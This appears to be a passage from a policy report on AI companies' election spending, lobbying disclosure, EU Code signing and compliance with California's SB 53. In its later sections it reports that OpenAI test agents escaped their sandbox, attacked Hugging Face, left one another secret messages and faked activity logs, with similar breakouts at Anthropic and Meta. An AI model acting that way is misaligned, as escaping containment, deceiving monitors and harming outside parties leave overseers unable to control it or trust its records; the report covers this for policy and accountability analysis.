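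In *Election results*, the writer Molly White counts a race as competitive if it is rated "toss-up" or "lean", and sets aside those in which one side is a likely or near-certain winner. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that the crypto group Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

The best-known totals in White (2026), *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, combine crypto with AI. Super PACs from the two industries had backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. They had spent $74.7 million on losing sides and $28.3 million on winning ones. But crypto groups spent more than $64 million of the losing money on a single Senate race in Ohio, so these totals are weak evidence of how AI groups fared. It is also misleading to treat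 AI money as one side, because the two AI networks want different things. White notes that Leading the Future would hardly count Rutinel's victory as its own.

The next table therefore covers only AI money. It lists seven races with contested general elections in which one of the two networks had spent money, in either the primary or the general election. The figures come from White, Stan, and Miller and colleagues.

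| Race | Network | Spending | Outcome for the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Lost |
| Montana, 1st District | Leading the Future | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary | Lost |
| Florida, 25th District | Leading the Future | Over $300,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D), in the primary | Won |
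| Colorado, 8th District | Public First | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Won |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | Lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R), in the primary | Won |

Leading the Future won one of its four contested races, and Public First won two of its three. Seven races are too few to draw conclusions from, and party explains the results better than AI policy does, since the Democrat won six of them. Graham lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. Public First's Republican in Alabama also lost, although the network's position on regulation was the more popular one.

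Neither network took many such risks. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 per cent of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future probably didn't mean to take a risk in Montana, because Flint's district had looked reliably Republican when the group chose him.

A group also cannot count on a winning candidate's vote. The super PAC spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who later supported state AI regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries in the House, wants "federal guardrails".

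Even a small group of sympathetic members can be useful, because blocking a bill is easier than passing one. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can stop it. But the same rule makes it harder for his group to get the national framework it wants Congress to pass, which would replace state laws. If Congress does nothing, the laws in California, New York and Illinois stay in force.

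### Meta and Brockman pull back

Meta began withdrawing money before the election. Its main committee returned $22 million in July and August, and its California group returned $3 million in August, leaving $40 million of the original $65 million. The Daily Beast reports that a spokesperson told the New York Times the refunds were part of "adjustments" and did not elaborate. thezvi takes the withdrawal as more evidence that the political balance was shifting against the industry. That is plausible, but Meta could also have decided it had enough money for the races it cared about.

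In September Brockman backed out of giving Leading the Future a further $25 million. Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026) reports his explanation that the super PAC had become a "distraction" at OpenAI. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI's employees had objected strongly after the Bores race. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, said in October that he would not give again.

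Despite the retreat, Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that the group plans to spend again in the 2028 campaign.

### OpenAI's endorsements and its president's money

In May 2026 OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill and was urging other states to copy laws such as New York's. During the same months, a super PAC that got about a third of its money from OpenAI's president was trying to defeat a congressional candidate who had helped write New York's law.

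OpenAI and Leading the Future disagree less than they appear to. Both want one national standard, and both accept the RAISE Act in its final form. In July OpenAI warned states against going beyond a common core, and Leading the Future opposed Bores for having tried to do so. Brockman's donation is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's requests to California and Congress in August and September for stricter duties. He cancelled his second gift around that time, though he cited the distraction, not a change in policy.

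OpenAI's limited public response doesn't explain why its president, Greg Brockman, helped pay for a campaign against a legislator who wrote a state safety law, even though the company endorses such laws. Brockman made the donations in a personal capacity, and the filing supports that. According to Stan, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, but that remark was about the results of the spending. OpenAI didn't immediately respond when the Daily Caller News Foundation asked for comment on the super PAC's losses.

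Brockman's gift should not be treated as OpenAI's real policy, or the company's endorsements as a pretence, because OpenAI employees gave to the other side and their objections may have helped to end his donations. But the gift does show that one of the company's most senior people was willing to spend $25 million on a cause that fits poorly with the company's later requests. Legislators can reasonably ask which view would prevail if a demanding bill came close to passing. Anthropic doesn't have this problem so far, because Amodei and the company donated to the same network, and their donations match their public statements.

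### What lobbying reports leave out

Companies spend on elections to help decide who makes the laws, and they lobby to influence the people already in office. Companies that lobby the federal government must file quarterly reports, and California has a similar system, but neither system requires a company to say whether it supported or opposed a bill.

The totals also combine spending on many subjects. Meta, Google and Microsoft lobby on privacy, competition and tax as well as AI, so their totals will tend to be larger than Anthropic's or OpenAI's even if the three companies barely lobby on frontier safety. If a company spends $5 million and lists forty bills, its lobbying report doesn't show whether it spent $4 million or $40,000 on an AI safety bill on that list.

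A company's reported lobbying total omits some of its efforts to influence policy. Federal law generally counts people as lobbyists only if they spend at least a fifth of their working time for a client on lobbying, so a chief executive can meet senators without registering. Trade associations report their lobbying under their own names. Donations to groups such as Public First Action are not lobbying expenses, even though Anthropic gave that group $40 million partly to promote particular policies.

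Lobbying reports also do not include the text a company proposes. A filing could have recorded that Anthropic was discussing AI legislation with Congress in autumn 2026, but only a leak revealed the terms of its draft bill.

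## What companies did once rules applied to them

Frontier developers have had duties under European law since August 2025 and under California's SB 53 since January 2026. Their conduct since then is a check on their earlier statements, because a company has to do much more to obey a law than to support or oppose a bill.

### Signing the EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act places binding duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice, written by independent experts, as one way to meet those duties. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers, while the safety and security chapter applies only to the few that make the most advanced models.

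Companies that sign the Code have the same legal duties under the Act as those that don't, but they can show that they comply by following the Code. Other companies must prove compliance some other way, with more paperwork and less certainty that regulators will accept the result. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

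Signing the Code is weaker evidence of a company's views than endorsing a bill, because the AI Act was already law and even a company that disliked every duty in it had good reason to sign. The early stakes were also low, since the duties took effect on 2 August 2025 but the Commission could not begin enforcing them until a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

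Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed all three chapters of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, xAI signed only the one on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went well beyond the AI Act. The Commission has since confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to comply, but this doesn't answer Kaplan, because an adequate code can still contain more than the law requires. Meta remains free to argue for a narrower reading of its duties, but it has to prove that it has met them without the Code, which is harder.

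xAI said that it "supports AI safety", in a statement carried by The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. Outlook Business (2025) reported that it considered the rules on transparency and copyright harmful. The safety chapter is the only one that applies specifically to the most advanced models, so xAI accepted the part of the Code closest to SB 53. It objected to the parts that apply to everyone, and it must still satisfy the Act on those subjects by other means.

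Three of the companies that signed the whole Code (Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) had opposed California's SB 1047 the year before. Only OpenAI has a recorded explanation. It said the federal government should manage such risks, and in 2025 it argued that California would mostly be duplicating the European duties. OpenAI was thus objecting to a second set of rules rather than to the rules themselves. A simpler explanation, which fits all three companies, is that opposition could still stop SB 1047 in 2024, as it did, whereas refusing to sign the Code would not have removed any duty under the AI Act.

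### Frameworks under SB 53

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Anthropic, the framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI systems, and loss of control. It sorts models into tiers by their capabilities in each area and describes how the company approaches mitigations, protects model weights, and responds to incidents.

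Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covers similar ground to the framework SB 53 requires, but it remains a separate, voluntary document that the law doesn't oblige Anthropic to follow. The pledge to pause that Anthropic dropped in February 2026 was in this voluntary policy.

OpenAI entered 2026 with its Preparedness Framework, a safety policy that predates SB 53. Critics soon accused the company of breaking the framework and argued that the law had made its promises binding. OpenAI publicly disputed their reading of the framework but not the idea that the law applied to it. A company is less exposed to such accusations if it keeps its most ambitious promises in a separate voluntary document, so the law perversely rewards companies for putting their strongest commitments where the state can't enforce them.

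### What the frameworks commit companies to

The most detailed assessment of these documents was done before SB 53 took effect, so it shows what companies had promised before they had to. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

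They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion. For example, if there were two equally weighted criteria, and one company scored 60 and 0 while another scored 0 and 40, their overall scores would be 30 and 20, but the peer ceiling would be 50. For the real frameworks the ceiling was 54 per cent, three times the median score, so companies could have improved a great deal by copying one another.

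| Part of the framework | What it should contain | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | How the company finds known and unknown risks | 16 per cent | 47 per cent |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk is acceptable, and how to measure it | 17 per cent | 39 per cent |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards, and checks that they work | 21 per cent | 54 per cent |
| Risk governance | Who decides, and who checks the decision | 20 per cent | 75 per cent |

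The governance gap is the hardest to excuse, because a company can appoint a risk officer or involve its internal auditors without any scientific advance. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Anthropic scored 75 per cent on having an executive responsible for risk, while most of the others scored zero.

Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development. This wording matters more now that California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, because a company that promises only to consider a pause can comply without pausing. Stelling and colleagues noted that it was legally unclear what would count as a violation.

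The scores measure only whether a company had put a commitment in writing, so they don't show how good the commitment was or what the company did in practice. A careful company with a short document would score badly. The scoring also involved judgement, and the benchmark came from earlier work by a group that included Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the study. The benchmark was based on industries with decades of practice, so it was bound to produce low marks for a young one, as the study acknowledges. The ranking is probably more reliable than the percentages.

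### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation that a developer had broken SB 53 came less than six weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and rated it "high" for cybersecurity risk, the first of its models to reach that level. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group. The group argued that the rating required OpenAI to keep a promise in its framework to add special safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have added them.

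OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the framework required those safeguards only for a model that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI's tests had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, and its internal Safety Advisory Group agreed. But OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report released with the model.

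Nathan Calvin of Encode didn't find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have settled any doubt before the release, and that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the world on tests of autonomous work.

OpenAI's position has two weaknesses even if its reading of the framework is right. OpenAI could easily have removed the ambiguity by publishing a revised framework, as SB 53 allows. Its defence also depends on a finding that the model lacks autonomy, but the company relies on proxy tests for autonomy and admits that it has no definitive way to measure it. The Midas Project, however, was working from published documents and had not seen OpenAI's internal evidence.

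The dispute exposes a gap in SB 53. The law excuses statements that a company makes reasonably and in good faith, but that exemption might not cover a failure to follow the company's own framework. If courts accept ambiguity as a defence, developers will have a reason to write ambiguous frameworks. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little.

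The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny an investigation. It has not announced a penalty over the release.

### The break-in that OpenAI didn't have to report

The attack on Hugging Face in July tested SB 53's reporting rules. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, went through the definition of a critical safety incident, which is the same in all three state laws. Since the attack had injured nobody, only the category for deception could apply, and it has three parts:

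- **The model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring.** This was arguable in July, because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.
- **It did so outside a test designed to produce that behaviour.** This was probably true. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills on set tasks, not inviting them to attack a real company.
- **The incident demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.** This was the hardest to show, because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

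KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. This overstates the exclusion, which covers only tests meant to elicit the deception itself.

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Later that month, METR found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Those findings make it much easier to show that the attack met the first part of the definition. Snow may still have been right, because the third part remains doubtful, but he spoke before the best evidence of deception was public.

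OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing its role when the state did not think the company was required to. But Hugging Face had announced the breach five days earlier, and OpenAI was not fully open. METR and Redwood Research, the outside groups that investigated, could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May. They also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or its response. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to another attack, on a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed.

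The Next Web reported that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts in the days after OpenAI's announcement. SB 53 did not cover those either. Anthropic had endorsed the law and Meta had not, but both disclosed their breakouts only after OpenAI did.

At the same August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, but checking whether the company follows it is much harder. Companies also send their summaries of risks from internal use to the state in confidence.

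### California's suit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and subpoenaed OpenAI in September (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). He sued the company on 16 November, basing the case on California's unfair competition law and on public nuisance rather than on SB 53. The unfair competition law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance is an old doctrine against conduct that harms the community.

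The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming to test its models under strict control. It alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards during testing, missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It also cites OpenAI's admission that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 known incidents, but IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

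The allegation that OpenAI obstructed the investigation bears most on its public position. The state claims that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If that is true, the company was withholding information about loss-of-control incidents within three months of asking California, in August, to tighten SB 53's rules on them. The allegation makes OpenAI's support for stricter rules less impressive, though the two aren't strictly contradictory, because a company may favour stricter rules for everyone and still follow its lawyers' advice when it is the target.

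OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said California's lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem he said every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards, and said the company had engaged constructively with Attorney General Rob Bonta's office (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

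The older laws Bonta chose let him ask a judge to order changes to OpenAI's testing and take any profits it made from unlawful practices. SB 53's fines don't offer those remedies, so his choice doesn't mean he thinks OpenAI complied with SB 53. He also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and the total would depend mostly on what the court counts as a violation. With two named defendants, 80 violations would come to $400,000, less than a single maximum fine under SB 53. If the court instead counted each of 100,000 misled customers as a violation, the total would be $500 million.

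In September, Bonta said that his office was "looking very closely" at Anthropic as well as OpenAI, Cheng (2026) reported in *Rob Bonta*. He has not sued Anthropic.

### xAI's lawsuits

xAI, which now calls itself SpaceXAI, is the frontier developer that has fought state AI laws most directly. On 29 December 2025 it sued to overturn California's AB 2013, three days before that law took effect. AB 2013 has nothing to do with catastrophic risk. As Goodwin (2026) explains, it requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of the data they trained on, covering twelve kinds of information, for systems released since January 2022.

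According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, xAI argues that the law violates the First Amendment because it forces the company to speak and discriminates by viewpoint in doing so. xAI also argues that making it reveal trade secrets destroys its property, and that the law is too vague for a company to know what it must disclose.

In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He found that xAI relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry and had not shown that it was likely to win, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. As of July, a ruling was expected later in the year, according to *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page by the CAIDP, an advocacy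 group that supports the law.

The free speech argument could also affect SB 53. Courts apply different levels of scrutiny to laws that compel speech. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which few such laws survive. Bernal applied an intermediate level, and California argues for the most lenient one, under which a state needs only a reasonable basis for requiring the information. A broad ruling for xAI could endanger the frameworks and reports that SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws require. A ruling for California would not fully protect them, because a court could uphold a duty to summarise facts about training data and still strike down a duty to publish risk assessments. Opponents of xAI's suit told Transformer that xAI would probably lose.

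xAI filed its suit against Colorado's AI Act, which the state has since replaced, on 9 April 2026, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *xAI Takes AI Transparency Fight to 9th Circuit*. xAI has not sued over SB 53. Its conduct has been consistent since it signed only part of the European Code: it accepts safety rules, or at least doesn't fight them, and it resists disclosure about its data.

### Endorsers and the rest

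| Company | Position on SB 53 before it became law | EU Code | Conduct since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Endorsed it | Signed | Published a compliance framework before the law took effect; disclosed breakouts after OpenAI did |
| OpenAI | Sought an exemption; not registered | Signed | Disputed an alleged breach; disclosed the Hugging Face attack; California has sued it |
| Google | Not registered | Signed | No alleged breach found |
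| Microsoft | Not registered | Signed | No alleged breach found |
| Meta | Not registered | Refused | Disclosed a breakout after OpenAI did |
| xAI | Not registered | Signed the safety chapter only | Sued over a different California law and Colorado's AI Act |

There is too little evidence to tell whether companies that backed SB 53 complied earlier or more fully than the others. Anthropic is the only endorser among the six, so any difference between the groups could be specific to Anthropic. It published its framework on time, but the law set the same deadline for every company, and most of these developers already had some kind of framework.

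Anthropic's first place in the ranking by Stelling and colleagues is weak evidence that companies that endorse legislation have better safety frameworks. Anthropic would have had a one in twelve chance of coming first even if endorsement had nothing to do with the quality of a framework. The study also measured promises that Anthropic made before the law applied, which fits the view that it endorsed SB 53 partly because it already did most of what the law required. Anthropic did no better than its rivals on pledges to pause, which are among the most burdensome promises. KQED reported that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned these pledges.

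The number of accusations against a company is also a poor measure of its compliance. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking a promise because OpenAI had made a fairly specific one and had published the risk rating that seemed to trigger it. A vaguer framework gives watchdogs little to check, so a company with a clean record may just have disclosed less. The absence of complaints against Google and Microsoft is therefore weak evidence that they complied better than OpenAI.

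The compliance audits that begin in Illinois in 2028 should provide better evidence, because they will let outsiders compare all the companies on the same question for the first time.
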